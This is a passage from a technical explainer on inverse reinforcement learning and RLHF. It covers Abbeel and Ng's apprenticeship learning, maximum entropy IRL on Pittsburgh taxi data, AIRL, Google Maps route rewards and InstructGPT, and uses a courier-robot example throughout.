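| 1 | (2, −1) | 3 | 8 | 16 | Detour |
| 2 | (−1, −6) | −8 | −4 | −8 | Path |

In round 1, the learner can compare the owner only with the short route. The owner takes two more steps and crosses one fewer bed, so the weights reward steps and penalize beds, and the learner takes the detour. The owner takes four fewer steps than the detour, so the round 2 weights penalize steps as well as beds, and the learner takes the path. Its features now match the owner's exactly, so the margin in round 3 is zero and the algorithm stops.

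The learner has matched the owner's performance but has not recovered the owner's weights, which are (−1, −5). Any bed penalty above 2 steps makes the path the best route, so the demonstration is consistent with both 5 and 6. The max-margin step gives 6 because at that penalty the short route and the detour score below the path by the same amount.

In larger problems, the algorithm ends with a list of policies. For any weights, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the weights. A person can look through the policies and pick one, or the algorithm can compute the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to the expert's. To follow the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random before each run and uses it until the run ends.

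Other methods changed how the comparison works. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning, which accounts for how far each alternative departs from the demonstrated behavior. Syed and colleagues' method is a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert.

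### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features, each between 0 and 1, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither bound depends on the number of states, so a problem can be very large as long as a few features describe what matters. The bounds are cautious, however. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the second one asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

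The first experiment needed far fewer. Abbeel and Ng used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. Each region had its own feature, and about one in ten carried a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The expert followed the optimal policy.

Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three ways of imitating the expert directly. The first copied the expert's action in any square the demonstrations covered and acted at random elsewhere. The second chose actions in each region as often as the expert had chosen them there, and the third always took the expert's most common action in the region. IRL approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The first imitation method needed far more, and the two region-based methods never reached that level because the best action varies within a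 region. IRL needed even fewer demonstrations when the regions that carried rewards were specified in advance.

The conditions favored IRL because the features could express the true reward exactly and the algorithm knew the transition probabilities. Abbeel and Ng also scored the algorithm by the best policy on its list, which a user who doesn't know the true reward could not reliably identify.

The second experiment used a driving simulator in which the car traveled at 25 meters per second, faster than the rest of the traffic. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style.

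The learned policies visibly reproduced all five styles, including the dangerous ones. In the "nice" style, both the demonstrator and the learned policy spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy almost never collided. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. They differed more in how much time they spent in the middle lane, which was 47% for the demonstrator and 32% for the learned policy. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure performance directly and chose each final policy by inspection. The reward weights mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. For the nice style, they were negative for collisions and driving off the road, and highest for the right lane.

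### Copying the actions instead

The simplest alternative to IRL is behavioral cloning, which does not infer a reward. It trains a model, often a neural network, on state-action pairs from the demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state. It needs no features, transition probabilities or planning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity, effectiveness and broad applicability.

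The main weakness of behavioral cloning is covariate shift, where the states the policy encounters in use differ from those it was trained on. A small error takes the agent slightly off the expert's route, where it has less training data and is more likely to make another error. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one.

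DAgger addresses this by collecting data on the states the learner visits. The learner runs its own policy, the expert labels each visited state with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. In other methods, the learner requests a demonstration whenever its confidence is low. Both approaches need an expert to be available throughout training. It is unclear how much of DAgger's advantage comes from correcting accumulated errors. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), experiments that favor such methods typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's predictions during training.

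### When a learned reward transfers

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The reward defines the agent's goal, so the agent can use it to plan again when its surroundings change, whereas a policy specifies what to do in particular surroundings.

Suppose someone puts up a fence across the courier's path. A cloned policy that always starts by going north drives into the fence. A robot with the learned weights (−1, −6) can plan a new route, but the short route and the detour both return −8 under those weights. Under the owner's true reward, the short route returns −7 and the detour −8, so the robot might choose the detour and lose 1 point.

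A second demonstration in different surroundings would reveal more about the reward. If the owner takes the short route in the fenced garden, a bed must be worth less than 6 steps, and the original demonstration already showed that it is worth more than 2. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward learned from two experts who share a goal can transfer to any transition probabilities, provided the experts' own transition probabilities are sufficiently different. With a single expert, the paper's guarantee covers only small changes in those probabilities.

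*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, which shared a reward but differed in their transition probabilities. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then evaluated in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss in value compared with the expert, multiplied by 100. Rewards transferred poorly between any two environments in the evenly varied training set, while some pairs in the unevenly varied set were much more alike than others.

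| Method | Training environments | Loss, evenly varied set | Loss, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME, which learns one robust policy | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | Up to ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a cloned policy. Learning from ten evenly varied environments cut the loss to about a sixth. Much of that gain came from the variety of the demonstrations, since RIME also did well without planning again in each new environment. In the unevenly varied set, taking the environments in turn barely beat cloning in a single one, and choosing where the expert should demonstrate became important.

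The method in the last row estimates which environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no solution. In these mazes, the expert cannot reach any goal and wanders evenly, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

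### What the method costs

Each round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for the new weights. Arora and Doshi note that this step dominates the running time and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, a robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, and an eighth joint would make it a hundred million. Demonstrations in several environments add computation, since Villin and colleagues need an optimal policy for each environment.

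*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) avoids the repeated planning by expressing the whole task as one linear program. The method ran up to 100 times faster than existing methods in the paper's experiments, and it produces a single policy instead of a random mixture of policies.

The features are harder to replace, because the designer has to know in advance what the expert might care about. Abbeel and Ng prove that performance declines gradually if the features miss a small part of the reward, but a large omission can greatly reduce performance, and the algorithm will not detect the problem. Suppose the courier's designer includes a feature for steps but none for flower beds. The owner's path takes 4 steps, and no weight on steps alone makes it the best route. The algorithm therefore stops with a mixture that takes the short route two-thirds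 of the time and the detour one-third. This mixture averages 4 steps, which exactly matches the owner on the only feature in use, but the robot drives through the flowers on two trips out of three. Its average true return is −7.3, compared with −4 for the owner.

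## Inverse reinforcement learning from imperfect experts

Real demonstrators are inconsistent. Suppose the courier's owner makes ten deliveries, taking the path nine times and the short route once. If the owner always chose optimally, the two routes would have to be equally good, so the penalty for a flower bed would equal that of exactly 2 steps. The one trip by the short route would outweigh the other nine. Later IRL methods avoid this by treating the expert as Boltzmann-rational.

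### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's features. However, very different behaviors can have the same feature totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same team, gives the example of a driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one.

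To rule out such solutions, the team chose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the features. It has the form

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ′))

Here f(τ) is the vector of feature totals for trajectory τ, so w · f(τ) is its return, and the sum runs over all possible trajectories τ′. This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, where the options are all possible trajectories.

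The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

where L is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations and f̃ is the expert's average feature totals. The second term is the model's expected totals. If the expert crosses more beds than the model predicts, the update makes beds less costly. At the best weights the totals match, so the learner again performs as well as the expert. In deterministic environments the likelihood has no lower peaks for the search to get stuck on.

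For the courier, leave the detour aside, let a step cost 1 and let a bed cost c. The path then returns −4 and the short route −2 − c, so the model expects the owner to choose the path exp(c − 2) times as often. The owner chose it nine times as often:

exp(c − 2) = 9, so c = 2 + ln 9 ≈ 4.2

The true penalty is 5, and at that value the model would predict one short trip in about 21. With one short trip in 20, the estimate would be 4.9. If the owner had never taken the short route, a larger penalty would always fit better, and the estimate would grow without limit unless the designer also penalized large weights. The estimate also depends on the assumption that β is 1.

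### The normalizing sum

The sum Z(w) covers every possible trajectory. A robot with four possible moves has about 1.1 trillion trajectories of 20 steps, so a program cannot list them. Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories that start in state s. In a deterministic environment,

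Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s)) · Z(s′)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. A backward pass computes these values, starting from the end of the task. The probability of an action is then the share of Z(s) that comes from trajectories beginning with it. A forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state, which gives the expected feature totals.

The amount of computation grows with the number of states and steps rather than the number of trajectories. But the program requires the transition probabilities, and it has to go through all the states and repeat both passes each time the weights change.

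Random outcomes cause a further problem, because a trajectory then depends on luck as well as choice. The exact distribution is generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues approximated it by multiplying the probability above by the probability of each transition in the trajectory, assuming that randomness has little effect on behavior. Where that assumption fails, the model assigns too much probability to risky choices. If one option returns 0 for certain and another returns +2 or −2 with equal probability, the gamble's weight is 0.5 · exp(2) + 0.5 · exp(−2) ≈ 3.8, against 1 for the safe option. The model therefore gives the gamble a 79% probability, although the average returns are equal.

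Ziebart's 2010 thesis developed a version called maximum causal entropy, which averages over the random outcomes before applying the exponential, so the two options are equally likely. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) later used this version.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which the team divided into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

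The states were more than 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted turns of each kind and miles by road type, speed and number of lanes. The team assumed that drivers weighed these features the same way whatever their destination. To save time, the team summed over a limited set of reasonably good routes. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
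|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Best route under the weights from the row above | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than every alternative, though its lead over the models of noisy turns was small. Those models assume that drivers choose each turn with a probability that depends on the best route available after it. If three routes are equally good but two of them share a first turn, such a model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives all three the same probability.

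*Navigate Like a Cabbie* also compares the maximum entropy model with supervised prediction. The main supervised baseline counted which turns drivers had taken at each intersection on the way to each part of the city. For this comparison, the maximum entropy model trained on 80% of the trips and had extra features for traffic, time of day and individual road segments, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Its predicted routes shared 82.6% of the distance with the actual routes, against 72.5% for the fastest route and 62.5% for the counting model. It also predicted 93.2% of turns correctly, against 86.2% for the best counting model. Counting fails where few drivers have made the same choice before, whereas weights on road features also apply to roads that no driver in the data has used.

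These scores measure how well the model predicts drivers. They do not show that the weights are the drivers' real preferences, which nobody knows.

### A distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns one estimate of the weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the courier considers four possible penalties for crossing the flower bed equally likely before it sees the owner make nine trips along the path and one through the bed.

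| Bed penalty | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 25% | 58% |
| 7 | 25% | 12% |

The robot can use these probabilities to choose a new route if someone puts a fence across the path. The short route is then better than the detour if the penalty for a bed is less than the penalty for 6 steps, and the robot can be 88% sure that it is. If a mistake would be serious, the robot can ask the owner first. Larger problems have too many candidates to list, so the original method draws random samples from the distribution.

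### Estimating the sum with a trained policy

Dynamic programming is impractical for a robot arm with many joints and unknown dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the normalizing sum from samples instead. If a sampler produces trajectory τⱼ with probability q(τⱼ), then M samples give

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of sampler. For the courier's three routes under the true reward, Z is 0.0196. If the sampler picks each route with equal probability, a single sample gives an estimate of 0.0027, 0.0549 or 0.0010, depending on the route. If it picks them with their Boltzmann probabilities of 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%, every sample gives exactly 0.0196.

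The ideal sampler is therefore a policy that does well under the current reward without becoming completely predictable. Guided cost learning trains such a policy alongside the reward. The robot runs its policy, the new trajectories are used to update the reward, and the policy improves a little under the updated reward. This avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem in full for each update. The reward is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input, so nobody has to design features. The method reportedly outperformed earlier ones in simulation and on real robot tasks, including placing a dish gently in a rack.

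This procedure resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that the two are equivalent in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, provided the discriminator has this form:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ))

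The discriminator's output D(τ) is the estimated probability that trajectory τ came from the expert and not from the policy. The policy's probability q(τ) is known, so the discriminator only has to learn the expert's distribution, which maximum entropy IRL writes as exp(R(τ)) / Z. Training the discriminator and policy together is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL for three reasons. First, the Z that minimizes the discriminator's error is the sampling estimate of the normalizing sum. Second, with that Z, the discriminator's gradient for the reward is the maximum entropy gradient. Third, a policy that learns to fool the discriminator maximizes its return plus its entropy. Training a classifier can therefore replace computing the sum.

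### Imitation without a reusable reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which uses the adversarial approach to learn a policy directly. Its discriminator is an ordinary one that classifies single state-action pairs. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on new trajectories and updating the policy so that the discriminator misclassifies its behavior (*Imitation Learning*, 2021). Unlike behavioral cloning, this trains the policy on the states it reaches.

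GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. Once the policy perfectly matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output can't be used to tell which states are good.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep a reward that still works when the environment changes. They found that discriminators of whole trajectories learned poorly, so AIRL judges one transition at a time:

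D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The function g is the reward to keep, and h acts as a shaping potential. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s).

Without the split into g and h, f would converge to the advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the expert's usual choice. At the courier's starting square, the advantages are about 0 for going north to the path, −3 for the short route and −4 for the detour. In the original garden, an agent trained on these advantages takes the path. With a fence across the path, the reward is still highest for going north. The advantage contains a shaping term calculated for the old transitions, and this term no longer preserves the best policy when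 those transitions change.

Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if

- the true reward and g both depend only on the state,
- the environment is deterministic,
- every pair of states is linked through a chain of states in which each neighboring pair can follow directly from some common state, and
- training reaches its optimum, where the policy matches the expert's.

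Under the same conditions, h recovers the highest return available from each state, also up to a constant. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless when every run has the same length, but it matters for tasks like the courier's, which end on delivery. Adding 1 per step to the courier's true reward would cancel the penalty for each step, making the detour as good as the path.

In the transfer experiments, each method learned from demonstrations in one environment and then had to perform in another. In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze after the gap in the wall moved to the other side. Only the agent trained using AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action led the agent along the old, blocked route.

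In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" demonstrated running. The team then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the ant needed a new gait. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| GAIL, original policy | −58.8 |
| Trajectory-level GAN, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

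The ant trained with AIRL turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, while the ants trained with the other imitation methods failed to move forward. But AIRL reached 41% of the score possible with the true reward. On standard tests where the environment didn't change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its score on one running task from 1,839.8 to 891.9, so a reward that transfers better can be worse for the original task.

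*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists lower sensitivity to suboptimal demonstrations among AIRL's advantages and computational cost among its drawbacks.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

A reusable reward is especially valuable to a navigation service, which needs routes to any destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned such a reward from 110 million trips on a network of 200 million states. Google can calculate the reward of each road segment once, store it and use fast graph search to find the best route for each request, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

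The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also developed RHIP, which models the traveler as making noisy choices for the next H steps and following the best route after that. RHIP reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1 and maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited. Setting H to 10 gave the best accuracy and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL.

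The table shows the share of car trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the predicted route exactly matched the actual one. The richer rewards gave each road segment its own weight, and most also used a neural network. The Bayesian entries use a variant that finds only the most probable reward.

| Method | Linear reward | Best richer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
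| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

With a linear reward, the maximum margin method did no better than the hand-tuned penalties, and allowing for noise added about 3 points. Richer rewards added 5 to 6 points, and the three noisy models differed little. Worldwide, RHIP raised exact matches for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%. These gains are over hand-tuning. The study has no behavioral cloning baseline, so it doesn't show any gain over supervised training.

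The individual weights could also correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward that canceled the error. But the researchers acknowledge that the model will also learn some rewards that do not reflect what travelers want. One possible cause is that the trips came from people who were using navigation. Some may have followed the app's suggestions, which would make its existing routes look like their preferences.

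### A robot's own successes as demonstrations

A robot that sometimes succeeds can supply its own demonstrations. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) use this idea in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*. Their method trains a discriminator to tell the state-action pairs of successful attempts from those of failed ones. If D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from a success, the reward is

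r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log( D(s, a) / (1 − D(s, a)) ) )

where r_out is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight of the extra term and "clip" limits its size. The logarithm has the same form as AIRL's reward, but the robot's successes replace the expert's demonstrations, and the collection grows during training. Tsao and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, with D estimated by counting past visits, any policy that is best for this reward is also best for r_out.

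π₀, a pretrained robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time on four simulated tasks. With the method, it reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with r_out alone. On a real robot arm, the method reached over 80% success on three tasks, two of which the robot failed to learn from r_out alone.

Adding a term that trained the policy to copy the successes directly worked less well than turning them into a reward. When the robot instead started from scratch with 200 expert demonstrations, the new method and GAIL did equally well. Continually adding new successes therefore seems to help most when a robot already succeeds some of the time.

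### Learning rewards from expert text

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on expert answers, teaches the model to reproduce each answer token by token. This is behavioral cloning for text, and it has the same covariate shift, because the model trains on the expert's words but has to continue from its own when it generates an answer.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used IRL to train models that reason before they answer. The data contain the expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it, so computing the answer's likelihood would mean summing over the vast number of reasoning texts that could lead to it. The method avoids that sum by learning a reward, whose gradient has the same structure as in maximum entropy IRL: the average for the expert's answers minus the average for the model's own.

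RARO uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to the expert's and decides which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both earn a partial reward for a tie. An earlier design showed the critic one answer at a time, but as the policy improved, the critic could only guess and training became unstable.

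The experiments used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of general math problems; and poetry, for which GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
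| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Fine-tuning slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on DeepMath, while RARO raised it by 13 points. Training with an answer check still worked better where one was available. On Countdown, longer reasoning did not help the fine-tuned model, but it raised RARO's score to 61.3%, and the RARO model learned to try combinations, notice errors and start again. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems more often, but it was the only judge, and human readers might not agree.

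Sun and van der Schaar had already applied IRL to expert text in 2025. According to Cai and colleagues, they showed that a classifier trained this way can select the best of several answers, but they did not train the classifier and the language model together. RARO's critic can also select answers after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic is reusable, but it is much harder to inspect than the taxi model's weights, which Ziebart and colleagues could convert into seconds per turn or per mile. Cai and colleagues name a more interpretable reward as a goal for future work.

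## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Human comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but not perform. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot's body, for example, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Training may take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge, so researchers train a reward model on a limited number of comparisons and use it to score everything else. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

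### The training loop

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. A program cuts short segments out of the trajectories and shows a person two of them.
3. The person picks the better segment or calls it a tie.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, and the loop starts again with segments from the new policy.

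The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry model. Let R̂(A) be the sum of the rewards it predicts over segment A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R̂(A)) / ( exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A)) )

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose:

L = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

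The sum runs over all comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B and ½ for a tie. The person judges only whole segments, but the model can learn a reward for each state and action because similar states appear in many segments.

### One gradient step for the courier

Suppose the courier's reward model already contains the right cost of −1 per step and only has to learn the penalty c for crossing a flower bed. The path returns −4 and the short route −2 − c, so

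P(path ≻ short) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(2 − c) )

An owner whose true penalty is 5 prefers the path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. A model that starts at c = 0 predicts only 0.12. If the owner picks the path, the loss is −log 0.12 = 2.13, and its gradient is

dL/dc = −(1 − P) = −0.88

One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises c to 0.88, which raises the predicted probability to 0.25 and lowers the loss to 1.40. After two more steps on the same answer, c is 2.2 and the learned reward ranks the path above the short route.

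The steps shrink as the answers become less surprising. At c = 5, an answer for the path raises c by only 0.05, while an answer for the short route lowers it by 0.95. This owner picks the path about 20 times as often as the short route, so the changes cancel and c stays near 5. If every answer favored the path, c would keep growing, as it does in maximum entropy IRL when the expert never makes a mistake.

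### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this loop up to neural networks. People compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. On standard tasks, the agent never received the benchmark's own reward. The team used that reward only to measure performance and, for comparison, to generate synthetic labels with a program that always picked the clip with the higher reward.

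| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually slightly less efficient than synthetic labels, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
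| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the run, but changes in the background confused the agent |

Contractors gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks after reading a short description of the task, and team members gave the feedback for the last three. Each result with human labels on the standard tasks comes from a single run, so small differences from the results with synthetic labels mean little.

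Learned rewards sometimes worked better than the true one. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better on average than with the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely passes a car by chance, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People preferred clips that showed any progress toward passing, which worked as reward shaping. The agent trained on these preferences outperformed one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

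In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the score. With human labels, the agent failed to clear the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the objective from the early clips, and the new policy reached situations that those clips did not cover. Collecting comparisons throughout training corrects such errors.

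Christiano's team also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. If three models of the courier's reward put the bed penalty at 1, 3 and 5, they give the path a 27%, 73% and 95% chance of beating the short route, so that comparison is worth asking about. All three give the path a 98% chance of beating the detour, because neither route crosses a bed. The team called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random.

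The team also allowed for careless answers. Under the standard formula, the probability of a mistake is almost zero when one clip is much better. They instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and limits how much one wrong answer can change the reward.

Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

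### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn it into InstructGPT. A user's request, called the prompt, serves as the starting state, and the model's complete answer is the segment that people judge.

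| Stage | Data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts | The model learned to imitate answers written by contractors |
| Reward modeling | About 33,000 prompts | Contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts | The model wrote answers and learned from the reward model's scores |

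A ranking of 9 answers contains 36 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused overfitting: the reward model fitted its training data too closely and predicted new comparisons less well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single update solved this. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because a smaller model saved computing power and training the largest reward models could be unstable.

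The policy's reward included a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started from:

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. Papers usually write the weight λ as β, but this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter. If λ is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty limits overoptimization by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

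Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's performance fell on some public language tests, but mixing in more training on ordinary text greatly reduced the drop.

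Disagreement among contractors limited how accurately a reward model could predict their choices. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the method aligned the language model with a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The team also changed its instructions, asking contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

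### Preference rewards in current models

Developers now combine preference rewards with other training signals. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with both automatic checks and learned reward models. In other systems, language models supply many of the preferences. Lambert's textbook (2025, current version November 2026) describes how the field grew from the core methods of RLHF into a broader set of techniques for training models after pretraining.

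OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 says that the training data includes information from human trainers and that reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, also from 2026, lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the company's alignment improvements. Neither statement specifies how much of the reward comes from human comparisons.

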